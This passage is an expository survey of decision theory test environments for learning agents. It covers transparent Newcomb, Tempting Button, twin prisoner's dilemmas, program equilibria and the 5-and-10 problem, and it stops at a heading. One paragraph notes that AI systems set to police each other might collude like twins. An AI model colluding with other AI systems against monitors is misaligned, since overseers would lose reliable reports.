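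MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that some published versions of the problem use this rule, which is one reason people doubt that the problem is well defined. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the difficulty by banning the policies that cause it. This is awkward in a test environment, where the designer may not know which policy a learning agent will arrive at. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning what it would do for each thing it might see, and not on the decision it ends up making. This removes the circular dependence between the decision and the box contents.

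### Choosing the hypothetical

The usual repair is for the predictor to fill box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box *on seeing it full*. Every policy has a definite answer to that question. But so do other questions, such as what the agent would do on seeing the box empty, and the designer's choice among them changes which policy earns the most. With a predictor that makes no mistakes, the four policies earn the following:

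| Policy | Full if it would one-box on seeing a full box | Full if it would one-box on seeing an empty box | Full if it would one-box in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the second rule, the contrary agent that broke the original rule does best. It would take only box B if it saw that box B was empty, so the predictor fills box B, and the agent then takes both boxes. Under the usual rule, the same agent gets nothing.

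If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoffs under the usual rule are $990,000 for always one-boxing, $990,010 for one-boxing only if the box is full, $10,010 for one-boxing only if it is empty, and $11,000 for always two-boxing. The second policy earns $10 more than the first on average because the agent takes the $1,000 in the 1 percent of runs where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty.

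Transparent Newcomb separates EDT from FDT, which the opaque version doesn't. An EDT agent that sees the million already knows what is in the box, so its choice is no further evidence about the contents, and it takes both boxes. A CDT agent does the same. An FDT agent takes only the one box, because it picks the policy that is best on average over what it might see, without first narrowing the possibilities to what it does see. Decision theorists call this property *updatelessness*. MacDermott and colleagues attribute FDT's one-boxing here to updatelessness, not to its unusual view of causation, and point out that updateless versions of CDT and EDT would also one-box. One-boxing in front of a full box is therefore evidence that an agent is updateless, but it doesn't show which of the three theories the agent follows.

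MacDermott and colleagues observe that an ordinary CDT or EDT agent would, if given the chance, commit in advance to one-boxing on seeing the million, since this would raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. A designer who wants to test for updatelessness must therefore not let the agent make such a commitment before the prediction.

### Running the agent on something it may never see

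If the predictor is perfect, an agent that always two-boxes never sees a full box B. The contents of the box still depend on what the agent would do if it saw one, so the environment has to simulate that situation. It shows a copy of the agent a full box, fills the real box B or leaves it empty according to the copy's choice, and then shows the real agent the result. Showing the real agent a full box and then rewinding the environment wouldn't work, because the agent would start its second run remembering a million dollars in box B.

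Alexander and colleagues write an extended environment as a function μ(π, history), which takes the agent π as well as the history and returns the next reward and observation. Since π is itself a function from histories to actions, μ can evaluate it on any history at all. For transparent Newcomb, the first step is

μ(π, no history yet) = "full" if π("full") = one-box, and "empty" otherwise.

After the agent acts, μ pays out what is in the boxes it took.

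Transparent Newcomb uses only a small part of what the definition of an extended environment allows. Alexander and colleagues describe the NDPs of Bell and colleagues as roughly the environments that respond to what the agent would do in situations differing from the real one only in the latest observation. Transparent Newcomb is such an environment, so an NDP can represent it too. Extended environments can also respond to what the agent would do after a history in which it has done something it would never do. The earlier example of two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment, but score 1 and 0 in an extended one, depends on such a history. Transparent Newcomb doesn't need one, because an ordinary environment can reveal the difference between a one-boxer and a two-boxer by showing both a full box. But an ordinary environment can't use what the agent would do on seeing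 a full box to decide whether to show it one.

Alexander and colleagues use their two-agent example to extend Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's theoretical measure of intelligence. That measure is an agent's average reward over all suitably behaved computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment get the same Legg–Hutter score. If the average also covers extended environments, their scores can differ, depending on how one measures simplicity. Nobody can compute either measure exactly, so the team built a library of example environments for actual tests.

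### The tempting button

Tempting Button, one example in the library, closely resembles transparent Newcomb. An agent goes from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms have a button. In those rooms, the agent gets +1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing it. In a room without a button, the agent's actions don't affect its reward. Instead, the environment simulates the agent in the same situation with a button, and gives the real agent −1 if the simulated agent pushes it and +1 if it doesn't.

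Pushing a button has no bad consequences, then or later. Yet always pushing earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 a turn on average, and never pushing earns +0.5. An agent that pushes with probability *p* averages

0.25(2*p* − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2*p*) = 0.5 − *p*.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO also use neural networks, but adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The last column below shows how often an agent would have to push to get the same average, calculated from the formula.

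| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Matching rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

An agent that tossed a coin in every room would average 0, which is better than all four algorithms did. The algorithms did worse than chance because they learned from feedback on individual actions, all of which favours pushing. In a room with a button, pushing earns 2 more than not pushing. In a room without one, all actions earn the same.

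Pushing the button corresponds to taking the extra $1,000 in front of a full box, but the agent's experience differs. Buttons appear a quarter of the time whatever the agent's policy is, so an agent that always pushes keeps finding buttons to push. An agent that always two-boxes in transparent Newcomb sees almost only empty boxes, a pattern that is easy to notice.

These scores date from 2021 and come from small agents that weren't designed for such environments. The scores also don't show that the agents would have chosen badly if they had known what they were facing. Alexander and colleagues think an agent can't discover the pattern unless it asks itself what it would do if there were a button. Another environment in the library tests this kind of self-knowledge separately by showing the agent statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewarding it for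 correctly judging whether they are true.

Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, propose telling the agent what it would do in the other situation. They want computer-game characters to learn to ignore a player they can see, so the training environment penalises a character for acting differently from how it would act if the player were invisible. Their wrapper adds the action it would take in that case to each observation, so the character only has to copy that action to avoid the penalty. They argue informally that this should help, but report no experiments.

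A similar label in Tempting Button ("if there were a button, you would push it") would let an agent predict its reward in every empty room, but it probably wouldn't help the agent much in choosing actions. No action in an empty room improves the reward, and in a room with a button, pushing still gives a higher reward than not pushing. An agent that ranks actions by the reward that follows them would therefore keep pushing the button despite knowing the rule.

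### An agent that checks its own past

Alexander and colleagues also tried changing the agent. Their *reality check* makes any agent look back over its history before each action. If the modified agent would have taken every past action, it acts as the original agent would. Otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. They compare this to someone who suspects that they are dreaming and asks how they got there.

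The modified agent never freezes in reality, because its real history contains only its own actions, so in an ordinary environment it behaves exactly like the original. It can behave differently only in simulations, where freezing can make the environment easier to learn. One environment in the library gives the agent +1 if its action matches what it would have done had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 if not. A Q-learner's choices depend on past rewards, so the imaginary history eventually contains an action that it wouldn't have taken. The simulated agent then freezes, and from then on the environment rewards one fixed action, which a Q-learner can easily learn.

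In an October 2021 version of the paper, the team ran each agent for 100,000 steps on each of 25 extended environments, and again on each environment with its rewards reversed. With the reversed runs included, an agent that ignores its surroundings scores 0 overall.

| Agent | Original | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
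| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |
| "Simple" | 0.757 | 0.715 |

The reality check improved all four learning algorithms, PPO by far the most. But Simple, which takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation, scored best. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to their environments being unsophisticated. They also warn against ranking the algorithms by these numbers, because they mostly used default settings, which may suit some algorithms better than others.

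A later version of the paper uses a harder task, combining two of the extended environments with CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It is as if the player had several joysticks that all control the cart in the same way, but was penalized for using the wrong one. Alexander and colleagues ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes in each combination and repeated this ten times. The reality check clearly improved both algorithms.

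The reality check can't help in Tempting Button or transparent Newcomb, however, because both environments change only what the agent sees now, not its past actions. The simulated agent finds nothing wrong with those actions and does what the original would have done, so its score is exactly the same. The gains in other environments come from making the agent's simulated behaviour simple, and an agent can do that without getting any better at giving up $1,000 when it sees that the box is full.

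### Memory, random numbers and cost

In theory, an agent is a function, and evaluating it changes nothing. But a learning program stores its experience in a table or in the weights of a neural network, and running it carelessly can alter them. The library therefore separates *acting*, which returns an action for an observation without changing the stored experience, from *training*, which updates it. To find out what the agent would do after a different history, the environment has to train a copy on that history instead of the real agent. It therefore receives the agent's code, from which it can make as many untrained copies as it needs.

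An environment for transparent Newcomb needs only one copy of the agent. The environment trains the copy on everything that happens to the real agent, so the two stay alike, and at the start of each round it checks what the copy would do if it saw a full box. This fails if the copy and the real agent can affect each other. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads and writes files on disk, where the copy could change a file that the real agent later reads.

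Random numbers cause a less obvious version of the same problem. If the agent and its simulation draw from one pseudorandom generator, each query to the simulation advances the generator and may change what the real agent chooses. Alexander and Pedersen recommend giving each policy its own generator and advancing it only during training. Alexander and colleagues ask for agents that are *semi-deterministic*, meaning that two copies with the same training always act alike within a single run of the program. Such an agent can still behave randomly if all its copies read from the same pregenerated list of random numbers.

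Semi-determinism also affects which dilemma the agent faces. The library includes a repeated opaque Newcomb's problem, in which standard learning agents quickly learned to take one box. If the copy always does what the real agent is about to do, the predictor correctly predicts even a randomly drawn action, so one-boxing earns more.

In transparent Newcomb, whether the predictor's copy shares the learner's random numbers could have an even larger effect. Suppose a learner keeps a running average of the payoff for each action, with separate averages for full and empty boxes, all starting from zero, and occasionally tries an action at random. If the copy shares its random numbers, the box is full only when the learner is about to one-box. The learner therefore never takes both boxes when the box is full, and never observes that this pays $1,001,000. After its first million, it settles on one-boxing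 whenever the box is full. If the copy draws its own random numbers, the learner will eventually take both boxes by chance in front of a full one, collect the extra $1,000, and come to prefer two-boxing, after which its box is nearly always empty.

An EDT agent has a similar problem. With a perfect predictor, seeing the large box full and taking both boxes has probability zero, so the probability of any outcome given that event is undefined. A small error rate, such as the 1 percent in MacDermott and colleagues' version, fixes this.

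Simulating one copy of the agent roughly doubles the computation, which is practical for small agents. Some extended environments require far more. In one, the agent has to act as it would if its whole history had happened in reverse. Each new event belongs at the start of the reversed history, so the environment has to train a new copy from scratch at every step. Over 100,000 steps, this takes about 5 billion training updates, compared with 100,000 for a copy that the environment trains as it goes. Alexander and colleagues found practical versions of 23 of their original 25 environments and replaced the other two in the test set.

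No such copy is available for a human participant. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls the predictor's task "you-complete", because reliably predicting whether you will one-box would require a simulation detailed enough to amount to another copy of you. Neal reaches a similar conclusion and adds that a participant may do best by choosing at random if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

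An exact copy creates a further difficulty if the agent can reason about its situation. Neal argues that CDT recommends one-boxing in the opaque version when the participant might be a simulation, and the argument also applies here. The simulation always sees a full box B, so an agent that sees an empty one knows it is the real agent, but an agent that sees a full one could be either. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the real agent to find a million dollars, and if it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. A CDT agent that cares about the real agent's winnings should therefore one-box if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1 percent chance that it is the simulation. As in the opaque version, if the agent stores its probabilities, the designer can avoid this problem by reading them. Otherwise, the copy has to believe that the full box in front of it is real, and an agent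 that knows how the environment works has a reason to doubt that.

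## The twin prisoner's dilemma: environments that contain a copy of the agent

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the copy of the agent is a second player with its own reward. The transparent Newcomb environment also runs a copy, but only to find out what the agent would do.

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses small payoffs that keep the arithmetic easy:

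| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

Under these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the other player does, but each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. In a single round, mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

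An environment for this game needs two agents and a scoring rule. It takes an action from each agent and looks up the two rewards. It doesn't need to simulate the agents or have access to their policies, because the rewards depend only on the actions they actually take. To each agent, the other is part of the environment and cooperates with some probability *q*. Cooperating yields an average reward of 2*q* − 1 and defecting yields 2*q*, so an agent with an unrelated opponent faces a two-armed bandit in which defecting yields 1 more on average.

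The environment has to score each player separately. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* describes two underwater robots that each decide whether to repair a leaking oil well. Its payoffs are the ones above after subtracting 3 and then multiplying by 1,000. When each robot received only its own loss, the learning algorithms settled on not repairing. When each received the sum of both losses, they settled on repairing. Summing removes the dilemma because, in the payoffs above, cooperating raises the total by 1 whatever the other player does.

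### Three things "a copy of you" can mean

The twin version adds that the other player is a copy of the agent. A programmer can build this in at least three ways.

With a *shared draw*, both players take the same randomly drawn action. The environment can ask the agent once and use the answer for both players, or run it twice with the same random seed. The players' actions always match, so cooperating gives a reward of 1 and defecting gives 0. This is an ordinary bandit problem, and a learner can discover that cooperating is better just by trying both actions.

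With a *shared policy*, the environment draws each player's action separately from the same probabilities. If the agent cooperates with probability *p*, so does the twin, regardless of the agent's own draw.

| | Shared draw | Shared policy, separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Average when the agent cooperates | 1 | 2*p* − 1 |
| Average when the agent defects | 0 | 2*p* |
| Policy value | *p* | *p* |

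Under separate draws, the expected reward for defecting is 1 higher than for cooperating at every value of *p*. But the policy value is *p*(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*)2*p* = *p*, so the best policy is to always cooperate. This bandit NDP has the same conflict as the Newcomb bandit. A learner that ranks actions by their average reward shifts towards defecting, and so does its twin, until both get 0.

The two encodings also differ in which action a decision theory recommends. If the environment queries the agent once and uses the answer for both players, the agent's action causes the twin's, so a CDT agent that knows this cooperates. If the environment runs the agent twice with the same seed, the rewards are the same, but a CDT agent that knows the set-up defects because neither run affects the other. If the two actions are drawn separately, an EDT agent that knows its own *p* also defects, just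 as it takes both boxes in the Newcomb bandit.

Always cooperating is the best policy under separate draws only because two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a cooperator paired with each other. If the lone defector got 4 instead of 2, the policy value would be *p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2*p*², and a policy that cooperates three times in four would earn 1.125, compared with 1 for always cooperating. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* includes the condition that prevents this in its definition of the prisoner's dilemma, but for a different reason. Without the condition, players in a repeated game could do better by taking turns defecting.

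With *shared code*, both players run the same program, but the program may receive different inputs. If the input includes "you are player 1" or "you are player 2", a program that never randomises has four possible policies:

| Program | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates only as player 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates only as player 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
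| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer assigns the positions at random or counts both players' rewards, the program that always cooperates does best. If the designer records only player 1's reward, the best program exploits its own copy by defecting as player 1 and cooperating as player 2.

### What breaks the symmetry

The inputs to two copies of an agent can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. A label such as "player 1" is an obvious difference, but an agent that can read a clock or its own file path might also work out which player it is. A designer who wants identical inputs has to remove all such clues.

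A shared random number generator can cause a bug here, as it can in transparent Newcomb. Each call advances the generator, so calling it once per player gives the players separate draws, even if the programmer meant them to share one. The program runs without an error message.

When the game has more than one round, the way past moves are recorded can affect whether two copies keep the same probability of cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* describes a simple policy with five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Suppose two copies share these numbers but sample their moves independently, and only one of them defects. If each record lists the player's own move first, one copy sees "cooperated, defected" and the other sees "defected,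 cooperated", so they may cooperate with different probabilities in the next round. If both records list player 1's move first, the copies see the same record and cooperate with the same probability.

Learning separates the copies further. After a lone defection, the defector has received 2 and the cooperator −1, so if each learns from its own reward, their policies begin to differ, and from then on they share only a learning algorithm. Researchers usually train agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma this way. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained pairs of policies that remember one round, and found that they reliably cooperated only when the payoffs made cooperating the better choice regardless of what the other player did. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes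 two learners that end up with high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on their learning parameters. Since repetition alone can make cooperating worthwhile, cooperation between such learners isn't evidence that either treats the other as a copy.

### Twins that are only similar

The dilemma remains even if the twin is not an exact copy. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2. An EDT agent therefore cooperates if the probability that the other player cooperates is more than 0.5 higher given that the agent cooperates than given that it defects. If the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability *m*, whichever choice that is, the threshold is *m* = 0.75. The threshold for the predictor's accuracy is the same with the Newcomb bandit's payoffs.

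The same threshold applies to the underwater robots. In a version modelled on Newcomb's problem, one robot faced an opponent that matched its choice with a fixed probability. The learning algorithms repaired when that probability was high but not when it was low. Near 0.75, one of the algorithms chose roughly at random.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe imperfect twins more generally. They call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a *dependant*, and a *dependence function* F gives the dependant's policy for each policy of the agent. If F(*p*) = *p*, the dependant is effectively a copy. Given the policies, each action is drawn independently.

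In one of their examples, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, and her twin Theodora cooperates as often as the medicated Dorothea would, with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. In the game above, a policy facing such a twin is worth 2(0.8*p* + 0.1) − *p* = 0.6*p* + 0.2. Always cooperating earns 0.8 and is still the best policy, but it would not be if the twin chose at random more than half the time.

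In a second example, Theodora is more indecisive than Dorothea, and her dependence function is 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. An environment can implement this by running the agent three times and having the twin take the majority action with probability 5/6 and the other action with probability 1/6. If the agent nearly always cooperates, an occasional defection rarely changes the majority, so the agent loses little by it. In the game above, the best policy against this twin is to cooperate about 85 percent of the time, which earns about 0.74, compared with 0.67 for always cooperating.

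Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent could arrive at the best policy by giving some probability to being one of these extra runs. They prove that under certain conditions the best policy is among those that CDT then allows. In a twin game, the result depends on whose reward each player pursues. If each pursues only its own, the possibility of being the copy doesn't change the CDT agent's choice, because cooperating still lowers its own reward by 1. But suppose both players pursue player 1's reward, and neither can tell which player it is. Cooperating raises that reward by 2 if the agent is player 2 and lowers it by 1 if the agent is player 1. If the two cases are equally likely, cooperating yields 0.5 more than defecting on average, so the CDT agent cooperates. A designer who wants the twin game to distinguish CDT from FDT should therefore have each copy pursue its own reward.

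### Where the link is drawn

MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised causal graphs* to show what links the twins. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised graph gives each variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, so the graph can connect two agents' rules without an arrow between their actions.

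In their version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent can see that its opponent has identical source code. It knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both of them, but it can only find out what that policy does by deciding. They draw this in two ways:

- In the physical graph, the source code is a common cause. One arrow runs from it to the agent's decision rule and another to the twin's, and each rule leads to a decision. Changing the agent's compiled rule would leave the twin's alone.
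- In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the twin's. Changing the agent's rule means changing how the source code compiles everywhere, so the twin's rule changes too.

The decision theories perform different operations on these graphs. *Intervening* on a node means setting it from outside, which cuts the arrows into it and affects only the nodes downstream of it. *Conditioning* on a node means learning its value, which can also change beliefs about its causes and their other effects.

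| Theory | Operation | Effect on the twin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Intervenes on the decision, in the physical graph | None | Defects |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the decision rule, in the physical graph | None, because the common cause lies upstream | Defects |
| EDT | Conditions on the decision, in either graph | The decision is evidence about the rule, and so about the twin | Cooperates |
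| FDT | Intervenes on the decision rule, in the logical graph | The twin's rule lies downstream | Cooperates |

Updateless CDT one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem, as FDT does, but it defects against a twin, so only the twin environment distinguishes the two theories. Updateless EDT makes the same choice as FDT in all three environments, so they can't distinguish it from FDT. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT and FDT differ only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

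The correct graph depends on how the programmer creates the twin. The common-cause graph fits an environment that starts both players from one source file. An NDP draws the twin's action from the agent's current policy, so the agent's policy physically affects the twin's, and the graph needs an arrow from the first to the second. An updateless CDT agent that knows this would cooperate, even though any given policy gets the same reward in both environments.

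The graphs also show what each agent would have to learn. An EDT agent needs only to watch similar agents play against their twins and record the results. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns actions that no predictor could have foreseen. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could learn what would happen if its source code compiled differently everywhere.

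Designers don't always want copies to cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues note that several AI safety proposals have AI systems police each other, in the hope that each will "defect" by exposing the others. Systems that reason about each other the way EDT and FDT agents reason about a twin might collude instead.

### Agents that work out that they face a copy

MacDermott and colleagues assume that the agent knows its opponent is a copy. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study idealised agents that have to infer this. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about which environment it is in and revises them after observing. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about which *universe* it is in, where a universe includes the agent's own behaviour and everything else. It therefore has to predict its own actions, and it revises its beliefs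 after acting as well as after observing. The agent chooses as EDT recommends, so if some of the universes it considers likely contain a copy of it, it treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other player cooperates.

In one example, two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates to influence later ones. Each assigns probability α to the other player having exactly its own policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from a wide range of deterministic policies. The two agents are in fact identical and follow the same deterministic procedure in a symmetrical game, so they make the same choice in every round.

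They may begin by defecting, but each matching round is evidence that they are copies. Let *m*ₖ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in all of the first *k* rounds against a defector. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other player is a copy are α to (1 − α)*m*ₖ, because an unrelated player would have had to defect every time by coincidence. Cooperating makes the other player's cooperation more likely by exactly the probability that it is a copy. The agent therefore switches to cooperating once that probability exceeds one half, which happens when

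α > *m*ₖ / (1 + *m*ₖ).

Suppose α is 0.1 and each of the first few rounds of defection rules out half of the remaining policies. After three rounds, *m*ₖ is 1/8 and the right-hand side is 0.111, so the agents still defect. After four rounds, the right-hand side is 0.059, so they cooperate from the fifth round on.

But if α is too small, the agents defect forever. The range of policies includes one that always defects, so *m*ₖ never falls below that policy's prior probability, and no amount of matching defection rules that policy out. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. An agent that treats its own policy as unrelated to everything else behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent and defects.

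An ordinary Bayesian agent can also cooperate, for a mistaken reason. Meulemans and colleagues give it a hypothesis that the environment copies its action, so that cooperating *causes* the other player to cooperate. It then switches to cooperation under the same condition on α. An observer who sees only the moves can't tell which of the two kinds of reasoning produced them. In an environment that queries the agent once and uses the answer for both players, the causal hypothesis would be true.

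Meulemans and colleagues also distinguish twins from players who share a signal. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a common device sends each player a private message, such as an instruction to cooperate, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Such a device can't support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player that disobeys doesn't expect the other to act differently. They define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each player considers what the others would probably do if it acted differently, given the similarities between them. Mutual cooperation between twins is an equilibrium of this kind. But the definition doesn't explain how an agent could discover the link between twins, so someone has to specify what the others would do, for example by requiring all players to share the same parameters.

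### Players that read each other's code

In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, the environment gives each program the other's source code before they choose. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, credits Tennenholtz with first studying this version, in 2004.

The simplest program that cooperates with its copies is IsMeBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two IsMeBots cooperate, and neither programmer could do better by submitting something else, because IsMeBot would defect against any other program. Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the programmers choose what to submit.

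IsMeBot is fragile, however. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the two texts no longer match and the unmodified copy defects, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two programs with the same logic in different programming languages would also defect against each other.

Critch offers a remedy called FairBot, which searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The opponent's code can be written in any way, as long as a short enough proof exists. Searching for a proof also avoids the endless loop that would result if each program ran the other to see what it does.

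Two FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability, which Critch adapted to proofs of limited length. Because each program needs a proof about the other, it might seem that both searches would reach the limit and both programs would defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to work out the outcome got it wrong at first.

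His result covers more than exact copies. Any two programs that cooperate on finding a proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other, provided their search limits are large enough and grow fast enough with the length of the opponent's code. With the payoffs above, IsMeBot and FairBot earn the following, assuming that FairBot's limit is large enough:

| Opponent | IsMeBot earns | FairBot earns |
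|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 1 | 1 |
| A copy with an added comment | 0 | 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| A program that always defects | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, each version of IsMeBot checks for its own text. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too. Against a program that always cooperates, it earns one point less than the 2 it would get by defecting.

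Letting the players read each other's code changes the dilemma. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues describe, the agent knows that its twin has the same code but not what that code will do. Here, the opponent examines a player's code before the player has output its decision, so each player can benefit from being a program that its opponent can prove things about. A CDT agent asked to *write* a program for this game would therefore have a good causal reason to submit FairBot. FairBot itself doesn't weigh the payoffs. It cooperates because its author programmed it to do so if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so a high score in this environment may reflect the author's reasoning more than the program's.

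## The 5-and-10 problem: agents that reason about their own code

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. There is no predictor, and no copy of the agent is playing elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, but everyone agrees that this agent should take the $10. The puzzle is how an agent could reason without mistakes and still take the $5.

The 5-and-10 problem is trivial as a two-armed bandit, and an agent that did badly at it would simply have a bug. One lever always pays $5 and the other $10, so a learner that tries each once has found the better one. If it keeps choosing a lever at random on 5 percent of turns, it loses an average of 12.5 cents a turn.

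The dilemma therefore lies in how the agent reasons, not in the payoffs. It arises because an agent that reasons about a world containing its own program may be able to work out what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem as their main example of why embedded agents are hard to understand. An agent that knows it will take one note still needs a way to determine what would happen if it took the other. Probability theory leaves this undefined, because the probability of an outcome given an action is P(outcome and action) / P(action), which is 0/0 for an action that the agent is certain not to take. Logic, on the other hand, allows too many answers.

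### A world that calls the agent

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote the world as a program that takes no input, calls the agent wherever the agent's choice matters, and returns the payoff. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent can read the source code of both. Newcomb's problem takes only a few lines in this form, because the world can call the agent once to fill the box and again to pay out. The 5-and-10 problem is shorter still. In the version below, U is the world and A is an agent that Demski and Garrabrant use to show what can go wrong:

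```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    else:         return 5

def A():
    go through all proofs up to some length
        if one shows "A()=5 implies U()=x, and A()=10 implies U()=y"
        with x greater than y: return 5
    if none does: return 10
```

Here *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent refers to its own source code by *quining*, a trick in which a program contains instructions for reconstructing its own text.

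The agent can't run U to find out what it would earn, because U would call A, which would run U again, and so on forever. Searching for proofs avoids this loop, as it does for FairBot. A simpler method would be to replace every call to A() in the world with the number 5, run the result, do the same with 10, and compare. When a commenter asked what proofs add to this, Slepnev answered that the world might call a second program that provably returns the same value as the agent. Substitution would miss that program, but an agent that searches for proofs can notice the equivalence. An agent facing a twin whose code looks different would need this ability to recognise the twin as a copy.

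### How the agent proves that the ten is worth nothing

The agent above takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better, but it takes the five if its proof search is long enough.

In mathematical logic, an implication with a false condition is true, so "A()=10 implies U()=0" is false only if the agent takes the ten and the world does not return 0. If the agent takes the five, the statement is true, and so is "A()=10 implies U()=1,000,000". To prove either statement this way, the agent would have to prove that it won't take the ten, but it gives up the ten only if it finds a proof that the five is better. Löb's theorem allows such a proof despite the apparent circularity.

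Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for whole numbers, is strong enough to reason about programs and proofs. If such a system can prove, for some statement P, that *if P is provable, then P is true*, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. For example, if it could prove that *if "1 = 2" is provable, then 1 = 2*, it could also prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't prove that every statement it can prove is true. It can prove this only for the individual statements that it can prove anyway.

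The usual argument for the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then P", and it can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove P. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true. This is L itself, so the system has now proved L, and P follows.

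For the 5-and-10 problem, let P be "A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P within the agent's search limit.
2. The agent finds this proof, or an earlier one of the same form, and returns 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent didn't return 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. Everything up to here follows from the source code of A and U, so the agent's own proof system can establish it.
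5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Strictly speaking, if the agent has a search limit, the argument requires the version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch used that version to show that two FairBots cooperate.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It is a valid proof that an untaken action would go badly, but its conclusion is true only because the agent does not take that action. The agent never believes anything false, so it has no error to discover. More thinking doesn't help either. With a low search limit, the agent finds no such proof and takes the $10, but raising the limit leads it to find the proof and take the $5 instead.

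People can have equally strange thoughts about the option they reject. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the ten and thinks that she would have to be blind to take the five. Her prediction is absurd but harmless, because she still takes the ten. The formal agent's absurd prediction is about the better option, so the agent never takes it. The problem interests Demski and Garrabrant because it shows that nobody has a good formal account of "what would happen if I did something else", even when the agent knows everything about the world. They don't expect intelligent machines to have trouble choosing between banknotes.

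### Is the agent rigged?

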